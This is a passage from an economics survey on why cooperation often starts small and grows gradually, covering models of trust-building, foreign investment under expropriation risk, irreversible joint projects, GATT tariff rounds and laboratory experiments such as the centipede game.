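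The plans that survive renegotiation avoid both problems by spreading the betrayals over the whole time that stakes are rising. The principal always has enough doubt about the agent to be wary of a jump in stakes, but never expects so much imminent betrayal that it would rather delay the next increase. When periods are very short, the principal's expected payoff at any moment equals what it would get by staying at the current stakes for ever with an agent it knew to be good. The principal starts at a fraction q^(1 + rc) of full stakes, where q is the proportion of good agents and c is the principal's loss from betrayal per unit of stakes. If half of all agents are good, r is 10% and c is 20, it starts at one eighth of full stakes.

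A principal that could commit to a plan would choose differently. If the principal loses more from betrayal than any agent gains, it prefers the equilibrium in which all the bad agents betray at the start. If it loses less than even the least tempted bad agent gains, it prefers the bad agents to cooperate for as long as possible and betray near the end, since it benefits from their work in the meantime.

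### Different degrees of untrustworthiness

Watson's papers have one bad type, while Hua and Watson allow a continuous range. In their model, the agents with the most to gain from betrayal leave first. At each moment the stakes grow at the maximum rate for the most tempted agents who remain, so growth slows as these agents leave.

Hua and Watson work out the case in which bad agents are spread evenly over a range of x. In their examples, r is 10%, c is 1, and the least tempted bad agent has an x of 10.01, barely above the dividing line of 10. If r is a yearly rate, their formulas give these results:

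| Share of good agents | Largest x | Opening stakes | Years until full stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 30 | 30% | 83 |
| 20% | 30 | 17% | 149 |
| 33% | 60 | 30% | 44 |

With fewer good agents, the principal starts lower and takes longer to reach full stakes. Raising the largest x from 30 to 60 leaves the opening stakes unchanged and makes the climb shorter, because strongly tempted agents are easier to draw out. (A remark in Hua and Watson's discussion suggests the opposite, but the derivatives they report agree with the table.)

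Most of the delay comes from bad agents who are almost good. In the first row, the stakes reach 82% of their maximum after about 25 years, and the remaining 18% takes another 58. If the range of bad agents begins exactly where the range of good ones ends, some doubt always remains and the stakes never reach their maximum. Still, a principal can obtain most of the benefits of cooperation long before it can be sure of the agent.

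The opening stakes are much more sensitive to the damage from betrayal. If c were 20 instead of 1, the principal in the first row would begin at 4% of full stakes instead of 30%. It would still achieve some cooperation whatever the proportion of good agents, whereas a principal that could choose only between full stakes and none would achieve no cooperation when good agents are rare.

Hua and Watson suggest venture capital as an application. An investor releases money in stages, and the entrepreneur can use it productively or divert it for private benefit. In industries that outsiders find hard to judge, the theory predicts smaller first investments and a longer wait before the company goes public. They cite two empirical studies of staged financing that are consistent with these predictions.

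### Cheats who can find new partners

So far we have assumed that a cheat loses its only relationship. In a large, anonymous society, it can look for another partner who knows nothing about its past. In the repeated dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.8, a cheat immediately gets 5 instead of 3, and it loses nothing later if it can begin fully cooperating with a stranger in the next round.

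A slow start to every new relationship can restore the deterrent, because anyone who cheats has to go through it again. The cheat feels the loss one round later, so a new relationship has to be worth at least 2.5 less than an established one. The society could achieve this with a custom of no cooperation in the first round, two thirds of full stakes in the second and full stakes from then on. Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, describes the early sacrifice as a bond that new partners post. This reason for starting small applies even when partners have no doubts about each other.

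The custom of starting small is fragile. If everyone else insists on a slow start, two new partners can safely skip it, because the prospect of a slow start with someone else deters them from cheating each other. But if every pair reasons this way, new relationships become as valuable as old ones and nothing deters cheating.

New partners may have no incentive to skip the slow start when they are unsure about each other. In *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (1996), Ghosh and Ray assume that some people are myopic and always take the immediate gain. New partners then have reason to test each other first, even if custom does not require it. Kranton reaches a similar conclusion when new partners are sufficiently unsure how much the other values the future.

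The more damage a myopic stranger does, the fewer of them it takes to make starting small worthwhile. With the payoffs above, cooperating at full stakes in the first round gains 2 if the stranger is patient and loses 1 if the stranger is myopic. If that round were all that mattered, a pair would want to start small only if more than two thirds of strangers were myopic. If the loss were 8 instead of 1, the threshold would be 20%.

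The presence of cheats therefore helps sustain cooperation among everyone else. Ghosh and Ray (2023) add in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* that if there are enough myopic people for any cooperation to exist, each pair's freedom to improve its own terms does not lower the best outcome the society can sustain.

Some evidence from developing countries fits this account. Ghosh and Ray cite a study of rural credit in Pakistan in which lenders gave new clients small loans to test them. They also cite studies from Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar to support the prediction that terms improve as a relationship lasts. When political violence disrupted Kenya's rose exports, exporters cut deliveries to old customers less than to newer ones.

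Another explanation for small first orders is that the buyer is testing whether a supplier is able to do the work. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, study this use of trial orders by firms from developed countries that look for suppliers in less developed ones. An incapable supplier cannot choose to pass the trial and fail later, so the speed limit does not apply, and the buyer can move to full orders as soon as it is satisfied. Laboratory games can separate the two explanations better than trade records, because the experimenter controls what the players know about each other.

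### Control over the stakes and visible betrayal

In all these models, the partners, or one of them, can control the stakes. If competition or technology raises the stakes by 10% a year, partners who need them to grow by less than 5% a year can keep to that pace only if they can limit how much of the growing opportunity they share.

The models also assume that the gain from betrayal rises in proportion to the stakes. If it rises faster than the gains from cooperation, the partners have to limit how quickly it grows. A low-stakes test is least useful against a bad type who wants something available only at high stakes. Such a partner has no reason to betray at low stakes, so passing the test reveals nothing about them.

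For starting small to work, the principal must also be able to see a betrayal. Otherwise, a bad agent could betray at low stakes and still advance to higher ones. In Hua and Watson's model, betrayal ends the relationship immediately. They assume this for convenience and think their results would be the same if the parties continued to interact, since the principal could set the stakes to zero after seeing a betrayal.

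Finally, the victim must be able to survive the betrayal. In these models, the loss shrinks with the stakes, so the partners can always test each other at stakes low enough for the victim to bear the loss. If even the smallest betrayal would ruin the victim, no stakes are low enough.

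## Foreign investment, tariff cuts and shared projects made in instalments

Even partners who know each other's character perfectly may have to raise the stakes in steps. At the start of a relationship, the value of future cooperation may be enough to deter cheating on a small investment or tariff cut, but not on a large one. The parties know exactly when each would cheat, and they plan the steps so that no one does.

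### A firm and a government that can seize its output

Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, studied a foreign firm that invests in a country whose government no court can hold to a contract. Their work appeared as a journal article in 1994. In each period the firm invests an amount I, which produces output worth r(I) and then has no further use. The contract promises the government a payment t out of this output, but the government can seize all of it. If it does, the firm never invests there again. Let V be the value of the payments that the government can expect from the next period on. It keeps to the contract if

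t + δV ≥ r(I)

This is the incentive condition again. The temptation is r(I) − t, the firm's part of the output, and δV is the value of future cooperation.

Suppose that an investment of I produces 20√I and that the discount factor is 0.8. The efficient investment is 100, which produces 200 and leaves a surplus of 100. If the contract is the same in every period, a payment of t per period is worth 5t to the government, so output cannot exceed 5t or the government would seize it. The firm does best to invest 64, produce 160, pay 32 and keep 64. If it invested 100, it would have to pay 40 and would keep only 60. Investment is below the efficient level because each additional unit increases the output that the government could seize, and so increases the payment that the firm must make.

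The firm can do better by postponing the payments. It could invest 64 in the first period and pay nothing, then invest 100 and pay 40 in every later period. In the first period the government could seize 160, but the later payments are also worth 160 to it then, so it waits. It receives the same total value as under the constant contract, while the present value of the firm's profits rises from 320 to 336. The delay does not weaken the government's incentive to wait in the first period. By the second period the payments are closer and worth more, so they deter the government from seizing the returns on a larger investment.

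A firm that can dictate the terms takes this further and promises less at the outset:

| Period | Investment | Output | Payment to the government | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 105 | 0 | 77 |
| 2 | 43 | 131 | 0 | 88 |
| 3 | 67 | 164 | 4 | 93 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 200 | 40 | 60 |

This plan is worth 361 to the firm. As the payments draw nearer, the government's stake in the contract grows by a quarter each period, and output can grow at the same rate. Cooperation continues after investment stops growing because by then the government receives 40 every period. The value of the firm's remaining profits falls from 361 to 300. Thomas and Worrall relate this decline to Vernon's "obsolescing bargain", in which a government gains bargaining power once a firm has sunk money into the country. In their model, the decline occurs even though none of the firm's money is sunk for more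 than one period.

Investment reaches the efficient level only if the government is patient enough. To protect an output of 200 permanently, the firm has to pay the government 200(1 − δ) per period. It cannot pay more than the surplus of 100, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.4, the firm's best plan is to invest 8, then 51, and then 64 in every later period. From the third period on, the government takes the entire surplus of 96.

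In the full model, output also varies at random. A good year makes the government more tempted to seize the output, just as a boom makes cartel members more tempted to cheat. The cartel lowered its price to reduce the temptation, whereas the firm promises the government higher future payments. The firm never takes back these promises, so investment can rise after good years but does not fall after bad ones.

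Thomas and Worrall find that the firm still builds up its capital gradually when plants last for many periods. A more serious objection is that both sides would gain by starting again after a seizure, so the firm's threat never to return may not be believable. If the government's worst punishment is a return to the start of the firm's preferred plan, investment still rises over time. But in an example with the same kind of production function, the discount factor needed to reach the efficient level rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

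### Seizures and staged investments

Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 less developed countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up their property, according to figures that Thomas and Worrall cite. Many of these seizures followed revolutions or independence, as in Cuba and Angola. There were no major cases in the following decade. The model cannot explain the seizures directly, because its contracts prevent all expropriation. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* presents a later model in which illicit deals lead to expropriation. In its data for 1990 to 2014, stronger protection for investors was associated with more expropriation, but only where people perceived the government as highly corrupt.

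In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka after its government nationalised the facilities of three American oil companies. With the aid already gone, the Sri Lankan government had nothing left to lose, and it nationalised almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities in the country.

Firms have also held back investment on purpose. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical and petrochemical companies built their plants in more stages than engineering or cost required, to have something new to offer when governments put pressure on them. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages. An executive explained that the company wanted to be sure the incentives were still there.

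Some contracts postponed the host country's share. The Andean Pact required new foreign firms to sell 51% of their ownership over 15 to 20 years, and many governments offer tax holidays in a project's early years. Another explanation for tax holidays is that a productive country may use one to show firms that it can wait for its revenue, which an unproductive country could not imitate.

### Why the party that could cheat is paid last

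Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, showed that postponed rewards are a general feature of such relationships. In his model, one party has to honour the current agreement but can leave before the next one, while the other can break the agreement at any time. If the second party's temptation to cheat is strong enough to prevent full efficiency, every efficient self-enforcing agreement settles, after a finite number of periods, on the terms that are best for that party. The initial balance of bargaining power affects only how long this takes. Thomas and Worrall's model fits this result at δ = 0.4, where the government ends up with the whole surplus even though the firm set the terms. At δ = 0.8 the efficient investment can be sustained, so Ray's condition does not hold and the firm can keep part of the surplus for ever.

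The same pattern can arise in a job where the worker could shirk. In the first phase, the wage just covers the worker's effort, and the hours increase. Later the worker receives everything the work produces. Loans to a borrower who could default also grow over time, and in the first phase the borrower hands over the entire output. The employer or lender earns more each period until late in the first phase and then earns nothing, much as the firm's profit in the table rose to 93 and then dropped to 60.

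This arrangement gives the employer a reason to dismiss workers just before their rewards come due. Ray acknowledges that if the employer can replace them at no cost, only constant terms are possible. Postponed rewards become possible if other workers can see how the employer has behaved, or if finding and training a replacement is expensive. Postponed rewards also disappear if the two sides bargain afresh every period with the same bargaining power.

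### Cooperation that nobody can undo

A government that loses a foreign firm returns to its starting position, but in other relationships a party cannot undo what it has done for the other. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, analysed two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. If one player fails to take a promised step, the other's harshest possible response is to stop raising its own cooperation.

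Suppose two neighbouring countries each have 100 polluting power plants, which they can convert to clean ones but not back. Each conversion costs the country that makes it 2 a year, after its own benefits, and gives its neighbour 5 a year. If both convert everything, each gains 300 a year. But if they agree to convert everything at once and only one does, the other gets 500 a year for ever, and the country that converted cannot punish it by undoing the conversions.

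They can succeed with smaller steps. At δ = 0.8, a country that converts one more plant loses 2 a year from now on. In return, it can expect its neighbour to convert more plants, each worth 5 a year from next year, or 4 in today's terms. On the best path, each step is therefore half as large as the previous one. The countries convert 50 plants each in the first year, then 25, then 12.5 on average, and approach 100 without reaching it. If they began with 60, the later steps would have to add up to another 60, and they would run out of plants.

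The plan holds at the first step because a country gains nothing by skipping it. A country that skips it receives 250 a year for ever from its neighbour's 50 conversions, which is worth 1,250, the same as keeping to the plan. Immediate conversion would be worth 1,500 to each country, so having to convert gradually reduces the possible gain by a sixth.

Cooperation can never be complete, because completing it would require a last step. Neither side would have a reason to take that step, since no further cooperation would depend on it, and if both sides expected this, neither would take the earlier steps. An endless series of shrinking steps avoids this problem.

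In this example, the path approaches the efficient level if δ is greater than 2/5, the ratio of the cost of a conversion to its benefit for the neighbour. At or below that ratio, each step would have to be at least as large as the one before, which is impossible with a limited number of plants, so neither country converts any. Countries that could reverse their conversions would have to be just as patient, since (T − R)/(T − P) = (500 − 300)/500 = 2/5, but irreversibility rules out making all the conversions at once.

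Costs and benefits need not stay constant. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which a player's own cooperation costs c²/2 and the other's brings a benefit equal to its level. Full cooperation is at c = 1, where the cost of a little more has risen to equal the benefit. At δ = 0.8 the best path then stays well short of it:

| Round | Constant costs and benefits | Rising costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
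| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 56% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 69% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

At a cooperation level of c, a small further step costs c per unit, and the other player's next step is worth 0.8 per unit today, so beyond 80% the cost exceeds the benefit. More generally, when payoffs change smoothly, cooperation stops growing where the ratio of cost to benefit equals the discount factor. Smooth payoffs therefore prevent the players from reaching full cooperation here, although they made a little cooperation easier to sustain in Bernheim and Dasgupta's model.

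The shortfall disappears as players become more patient. At δ = 0.99 the limit in this example is 99%, and the average payoff approaches the efficient one as δ approaches 1. Being able to undo a small part of past cooperation also helps. It makes cheating more tempting, because a cheater can take something back, but it increases the punishment more. If players can reverse even a small percentage and are patient enough, they can cooperate fully from the start.

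### Paying for a joint project

Lockwood and Thomas suggest that Thomas Schelling may have been the first to connect irreversible steps with gradualism, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Economists later applied the idea to shared projects, where partners cannot recover the money they have paid in.

Marx and Matthews (2000) study projects that become more useful with every contribution, and Lockwood and Thomas work out the best path for two partners. Suppose two towns are building a network of cycle paths that costs 120. Each unit spent is worth 0.6 to each town over time, or 1.2 in total, so the town that pays for it loses 0.4 and the other gains 0.6. The towns will contribute only if δ is above 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. At δ = 0.8, each town pays 10 of its 60 in the first period, then 8.3, then 6.9. After ten periods, they have paid for 84% of the network.

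A known deadline would make this arrangement unravel, but a bonus for finishing can prevent this. If each town receives an extra 4 when the network is complete, it is willing to make a final payment of up to 10 when it knows that completion depends on that payment. But the bonus must depend on the payer's own contribution. In an example from Lockwood and Thomas, each side gains a bonus only from the other's completion, and neither ever finishes, no matter how patient they are.

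Admati and Perry's *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991) looks at partners who take turns contributing to a project that is useless until it is finished. They contribute slowly, and if neither would want to finish the project alone, they contribute nothing, even when the project would benefit them jointly. Marx and Matthews found that this failure may disappear when the partners contribute at the same time. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, taking turns makes almost no difference to patient players.

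An unfinished project can also have value for a partner who wants to leave. In *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) studied negotiations in which each concession improves what the other side would get if talks ended. A party that conceded everything at once would give the other a good reason to leave, so concessions have to be gradual even though a breakdown would waste some of the gains. They point out that the same applies to a joint project if a partner can use the money contributed so far to carry out a smaller version.

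Pitchford and Snyder (2004) applied gradualism to the hold-up problem, in which a supplier that has made a large investment for one customer is in a weak position when the customer demands a lower price. Dividing the investment into instalments puts less of it at risk at any time. They mention procurement schemes in which a buyer orders work job by job, which may encourage good quality without a detailed contract.

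### Tariffs cut in rounds

Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lowered their tariffs in a series of negotiating rounds after the Second World War. Chisik (1998), in *Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements*, notes that average tariffs in Europe, Japan and the United States fell by more than 90% from the first round on. Later rounds made deeper cuts and covered more sectors and more kinds of trade barriers. From the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, members also phased in each round's cuts over a set period. Smaller agreements were also gradual. For example, the United States and Israel agreed to remove all tariffs between them over ten years from September 1985.

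A country that imposes a tariff can gain at its trading partners' expense, because some foreign exporters lower their prices to keep their customers. If all countries do this, they all lose. Unlike the conversion of a power plant, a tariff cut is easy to reverse, so if governments could not sustain free trade in the first round but could later, something else must have changed.

In Chisik's model, exporters respond to a first tariff cut by building factories and sales networks for the foreign market, which they cannot quickly put to other uses. A trade war would then hurt both countries more. Suppose cheating on complete free trade brings a one-time gain of 10, and a country loses 2 a year from a trade war that begins before exporters have specialised, or 3 a year from one that begins afterwards. At δ = 0.8, the present value of these losses is 8 at first, which is enough to sustain a partial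 cut but not free trade. Once exporters have specialised, it rises to 12, and the countries can remove the remaining tariffs.

Specialisation also makes exporters easier to exploit, because they must keep selling even if a new tariff lowers the price they receive. Chisik therefore finds that irreversible investment makes a new trade agreement harder to start and an established one easier to sustain. When investment is very hard to reverse, larger gains from trade can slow the tariff cuts, because they increase the temptation to cheat and reduce the losses from a trade war.

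Other models explain gradual tariff cuts through different changes. In Furusawa and Lai's model (1999), moving workers between industries is costly. After the first cut, workers leave the industries that compete with imports, and a country that restored its tariffs would have to pay to move them back. In Staiger's model (1995), displaced workers may lose the skills that earned them higher wages in a protected industry. They then no longer have those wages to protect, so the government can cut tariffs further. Devereux (1997) assumes that exporters' costs fall as they gain experience, which makes a trade war worse for consumers.

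The model in Bond and Park (2002) does not require such a change in the economy. A large country, which is tempted to use tariffs, makes an agreement with a small one that prefers steady consumption. As Chisik describes it, tariffs can start high and then fall, while the small country's payments to the large one increase. Here too, the party tempted to cheat receives more of its reward later.

The rules of world trade may also force countries to cut tariffs slowly, because they limit retaliation. In *Trade Agreements with Limited Punishments*, Lockwood and Zissimos (2002) study the rule that a country may withdraw only concessions equivalent to those it has lost, so it cannot respond with higher tariffs than the cheater's. They show that free trade is impossible under this rule. A country clearly gains at first from imposing a small tariff, and once its partner matches the tariff, neither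 is harmed much, so each country always has a reason to cheat a little. If the rules also limit the cheating, tariff reductions have to be gradual. Zissimos, in *The GATT and Gradualism*, argues that GATT's procedures for settling disputes gave patient countries a reason to limit their cheating.

### Other reasons for cutting tariffs slowly

A country might reduce its tariffs slowly even if it had nothing to fear from its trading partners. Mussa (1986) showed that gradual cuts are best if the cost of moving workers rises more than proportionally with the number who move at once. A minimum wage can also make gradual cuts better, because a sudden tariff cut would then cause unemployment. Governments that depend on tariff revenue need time to introduce other taxes.

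Domestic politics can also slow tariff cuts. Industries that compete with imports lobby against them, and may lose influence as each round of cuts shrinks those industries. Urpelainen's *Domestic Reform as a Rationale for Gradualism in International Cooperation* (2011) explains gradualism in terms of reforms at home.

Governments may also hold back concessions for tactical reasons. John Evans, a former American delegate to GATT, remarked that when countries expect further rounds, a tariff is valuable as a bargaining chip, whether or not it is economically justified. Chan suggests in *Gradualism in the GATT* that early participants may therefore offer fewer concessions than would be efficient, so that the expectation of future negotiations delays cooperation instead of supporting it.

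The history does not clearly favour one explanation. The United States had already lowered many tariffs for Canada, Israel and Mexico before it signed trade agreements with them, and their exporters had come to depend on the American market, which fits Chisik's account. But in the agreement with Israel, the most sensitive sectors had the longest phase-in periods, as one would expect if adjustment costs or lobbying set the pace. Chisik objects that if Mexico had mainly feared displacing too many workers at once, it would hardly have signed a trade agreement with France soon after the one with the United States. That is weak evidence against adjustment costs, because the second agreement may have exposed Mexican industries to little additional competition.

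## Laboratory games in which the stakes rise

The history of tariffs cannot show why governments cut them slowly, because several possible causes were present at once. In a laboratory, an experimenter can choose the payoffs, control what the players know about each other, and vary only how the stakes change over time. Raising the stakes gradually helped players cooperate in many of these experiments, but how much it helped depended on whether they could gain by cheating.

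### The centipede game

The best-known game with growing stakes is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). Two players take turns. The player whose turn it is can take the larger part of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass. Passing makes the pot grow and gives the other player the same choice. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the game with students in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). In their basic version, every pass doubled the pot:

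| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Both always pass | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so a selfish player takes. A first player who foresees this takes $1.60 at move 3 rather than passing and getting $0.80. The same reasoning applies at moves 2 and 1, so cooperation should again unravel despite the growing pot. The first player should take $0.40 immediately, although both players would get 16 times as much if they always passed.

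The students rarely played this way. In only 37 of 662 games did the first player take the money at move 1, but in only 23 did both players pass every time. McKelvey and Palfrey also ran a version with all the amounts quadrupled and one with six moves instead of four. The table shows how often the players who reached each move took the money:

| Move | Four moves | Four moves, amounts quadrupled | Six moves |
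|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15% | 1% |
| 2 | 38% | 44% | 6% |
| 3 | 65% | 67% | 21% |
| 4 | 75% | 69% | 53% |
| 5 | | | 73% |
| 6 | | | 85% |

Quadrupling the amounts made players somewhat quicker to take the money at the first two moves but had little effect after that. Adding two moves had a much larger effect. At move 3, the first player could take $1.60 in both low-stakes versions, but did so 65% of the time when one more move remained and 21% of the time when three did. How much the pot could still grow mattered most, much as the incentive condition depends on the size of present stakes relative to later ones, not their absolute size.

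If students pass because they cannot reason backwards, expert chess players should take the money at once. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this in *Field Centipedes* (2009). At chess tournaments, 69% of the players who moved first took the money immediately, and every grandmaster did. In a laboratory version, students took it immediately in about 3% of games against other students but in about 30% of games against chess players. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found the opposite in *Checkmate* (2011). Only about 4% of their chess players took the money at the first move, and none of the grandmasters did. Many of these players could solve a counting game that requires only backward reasoning, but those who solved it were no more likely to take the money early in the centipede game.

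The two chess studies are hard to reconcile, but both fit the view that play in the game depends mainly on what players expect of each other. In McKelvey and Palfrey's version, passing earns more on average than taking the money whenever the chance that the other player will pass next is above one in seven. Second players passed 62% of the time at move 2. Even a selfish first player therefore had reason to pass, because passing once and taking the money at move 3 would earn about $1.07 on average, compared with $0.40 for taking it immediately.

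### Doubt about the other player's type

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that rational players could have such expectations. They studied a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, in which each player thinks the other might be a principled type, such as one who plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. If the game is long enough, selfish players gain by acting principled, because a defection would reveal that they are selfish and end the cooperation. As Andreoni and colleagues point out, this can produce widespread cooperation even if principled types are very rare. Principled types need not exist at all, as long as people believe that others believe they might exist.

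The centipede game shows how a small doubt can have a large effect. Suppose each player thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is a type who always passes. A selfish second player takes the money at move 4, so the first player will pass at move 3 only if the chance that the other always passes is at least one in seven. If a selfish second player passes at move 2 about 32% of the time, seeing a pass there raises that chance to exactly one in seven. Including the 5% who always pass, the total probability of a pass at move 2 is then 35%, well above the one in seven the first player needs to pass at move 1, so the first player passes.

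In the four-move game, a 2% chance (one in 49) that the other player is an altruist is enough to make the first player pass. In the six-move game, 0.3% (one in 343) is enough, because each extra pair of moves divides the required chance by seven. McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results with a model of this kind, in which about one player in twenty was an altruist and players also made mistakes.

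Selfish players imitate principled ones only while they still have enough to gain from the other player's trust, so cooperation that depends on this imitation ends before the game does. In a game with growing stakes, it ends when the stakes are highest.

Laboratory tests of the theory have given mixed results. Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict play well. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) compared single and repeated games and concluded that reputation alone could not explain the cooperation in either, and that altruism alone could not explain it in the repeated games. People seem to cooperate partly because they like to and partly because they benefit from looking cooperative.

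### A fixed total divided between two rounds

If some people want to cooperate with a partner who also cooperates, letting them identify each other at low stakes may help. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that each pair played twice. In a round with stakes x, each player could either take x points or give the other player 3x. Each player got 3x if both gave and x if both took, while a player who took when the other gave got 4x. The stakes of the two rounds always added up to 10, and a computer randomly divided this total between them.

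The players were 110 students at the University of Wisconsin. Each played 20 of these two-round games, always with a new partner, and earned between $7 and $24 in total. The table shows how often they cooperated and how much a pair earned on average, out of a possible 60 points. A pair that never cooperated earned 20 points.

| Share of the stakes in round 2 | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 2 | Joint earnings |
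|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 20% | 16% | 27% | 27.4 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 40% | 24% | 22% | 29.2 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 80% | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs earned the most when 60% of the stakes were in the second round, and a curve fitted to all the results peaks at 65%. It was therefore best to start with smaller stakes, though not very small ones. Andreoni and Samuelson recommend making the stakes in the second round one and a half to two times as large as in the first.

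Their explanation is that people differ in how sure they must be of a partner's cooperation before they prefer to cooperate too. When more of the stakes are in the second round, players give up less by cooperating in the first and can gain more from making a good impression. More people then cooperate at first, including some who intend to defect later. The steady rise in first-round cooperation supports this view. If there were only selfish players and a few followers of tit-for-tat, as in the simplest version of the 1982 model, the selfish players would all switch from defection to cooperation at the same point.

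Cooperation in the large second round was rare. At the best split, the cooperation rate was 16%, not much higher than the 12% in games where a single round carried all the stakes. In games where both rounds mattered, only 11% of the pairs who had both cooperated in the first round did so again in the second, and in 55% of them both players defected. Players were still more likely to cooperate in the second round if both had cooperated in the first (28%) than if one of the two had defected (14%).

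Most of the benefit of starting small came from the small first round. Each decision to cooperate adds twice that round's stakes to the pair's earnings. With the best split of the stakes, the first round had 40% of the total but produced about 70% of the gains from cooperation. The experiment therefore supports starting with a small round, but it is weak evidence that cooperation at low stakes carries over to high stakes when players can earn more by cheating.

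Players became less cooperative with experience. In the last ten games, cooperation was 35% in the first round and 11% in the second, compared with 44% and 20% over the whole session. But the best split of the stakes hardly changed, with an estimated 68% in the second round.

### When the players divide the stakes themselves

A computer imposed the split in these games, but in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) the players proposed it. Before each game, both players suggested how to divide the stakes, and the computer picked one of the two suggestions at random. The study had 44 players in two sessions of 20 games and another 22 in a session of 40 games.

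Most players did not start small at first. In the first six games, 61% of players in the shorter sessions put most of the stakes in the first round on average, and 36% put most in the second. By the last six games, 54% preferred to start small. In the longer session, the share who preferred to start small rose from 45% to 64%. The best split was again close to one third in the first round and two thirds in the second, and players moved slowly towards it. By the fortieth game, the average player put about 62% of the stakes in the second round.

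Choosing the split also seemed to improve how people played. In the last ten games, pairs who chose their split earned about 10% more than pairs in the earlier experiment. This was partly because they had better splits, but even with the same, roughly even split (40% to 60% of the stakes in the second round), they earned about 19% more than pairs whose split was imposed by the computer.

Andreoni and colleagues suggest that players learn something about their partner from a sensible proposal. They could test this because a player who proposed one split and saw another knew that the partner had chosen it. In the last ten games, players who had proposed a roughly even split and then saw a different roughly even one were 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round than players who found that their partner wanted a very different kind of split. Over all 20 games, the difference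 was only 2 points. With only 44 players, this signaling effect is more an interesting possibility than an established result.

### Groups that succeed only if everyone contributes

Gradualism had a much clearer effect in an experiment where nobody could gain by cheating. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) divided 256 people, most of them students in Beijing, into groups of four. In each period, each member received 20 points and could contribute either a fixed amount, the stake, or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone did not, those who had contributed lost their stake.

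This is a coordination game, which differs from a prisoner's dilemma because a player who expects the others to contribute does best to contribute too. At a stake of 14, a player earns 34 points by contributing when the others do, and 20 by holding back. Since no one can gain by free riding, the only reason to hold back is the fear that someone else will.

Ye and colleagues compared three main paths of stakes, with 18 groups on each. The highest stake was 14 in 16 of the 18 sessions and 12 in the other two. The players did not know the number of periods or the later stakes. After each period they learned only whether all four members of their group had contributed.

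| Path | Stakes in periods 1–6 | Stakes in periods 7–12 | Groups that succeeded in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual increase | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 61.1% |
| One sudden jump | 2 | 14 | 33.3% |
| High from the start | 14 | 14 | 16.7% |

The final success rates correspond to 11, 6 and 3 groups. The gradual path clearly did better than starting high. Its advantage over the sudden jump was less certain (p = 0.06 for average success in periods 7 to 12), and the difference between the jump and the high start could easily have been due to chance.

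By period 7, the players on the gradual path had earned more on average than the others. Their groups had succeeded more often than those that started at high stakes, and at higher stakes than those waiting for the sudden jump. To check whether this extra wealth explained the result, Ye and colleagues gave ten additional groups a larger participation fee and started them at high stakes. Only 30% of those groups succeeded in period 7, compared with 66.7% of the gradual groups.

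In the first period, more than 90% of players contributed at a stake of 2, but only about 60% did at a stake of 14. Because a group needs four contributors, a moderate drop in individual contribution rates leads to a large drop in group success. If each member contributes independently with a probability of 90%, about 66% of groups succeed, compared with 13% at a probability of 60%. Groups that had failed rarely recovered, partly because their members could not see whether one person or three had failed to contribute. Groups that had succeeded nearly always succeeded again as long as the stake stayed the same or rose slightly.

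The sudden jump broke this pattern. About 70% of the groups had been succeeding at a stake of 2. When the stake rose to 14, the share of players who contributed fell by only 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by about 40. Fewer than half of the groups that had succeeded in period 6 still succeeded after the jump. When the stake rose gradually, more than 90% of successful groups still succeeded after each increase.

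This difference reflects the players' confidence in each other, which changed with the stake. The payoffs alone do not explain it. At every stake, a contributor could gain as much as they could lose, so a risk-neutral player should contribute whenever the chance that all three others will do so is at least one half. Ye and colleagues propose that people see success at one level as good evidence about slightly higher levels but poor evidence about much higher ones. In a small follow-up experiment with 24 people, players' decisions followed their stated beliefs about the others, and they revised those beliefs after each success or failure. Ye and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since people may report beliefs that justify decisions they have already made.

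### New partners and growing groups

After 12 periods, Ye and colleagues mixed players from all the paths into new groups of four and had them play eight more periods at the highest stake. Players from the gradual path were more willing to contribute at first, with 86.1% contributing in the first of these periods, compared with 73.9% of the others.

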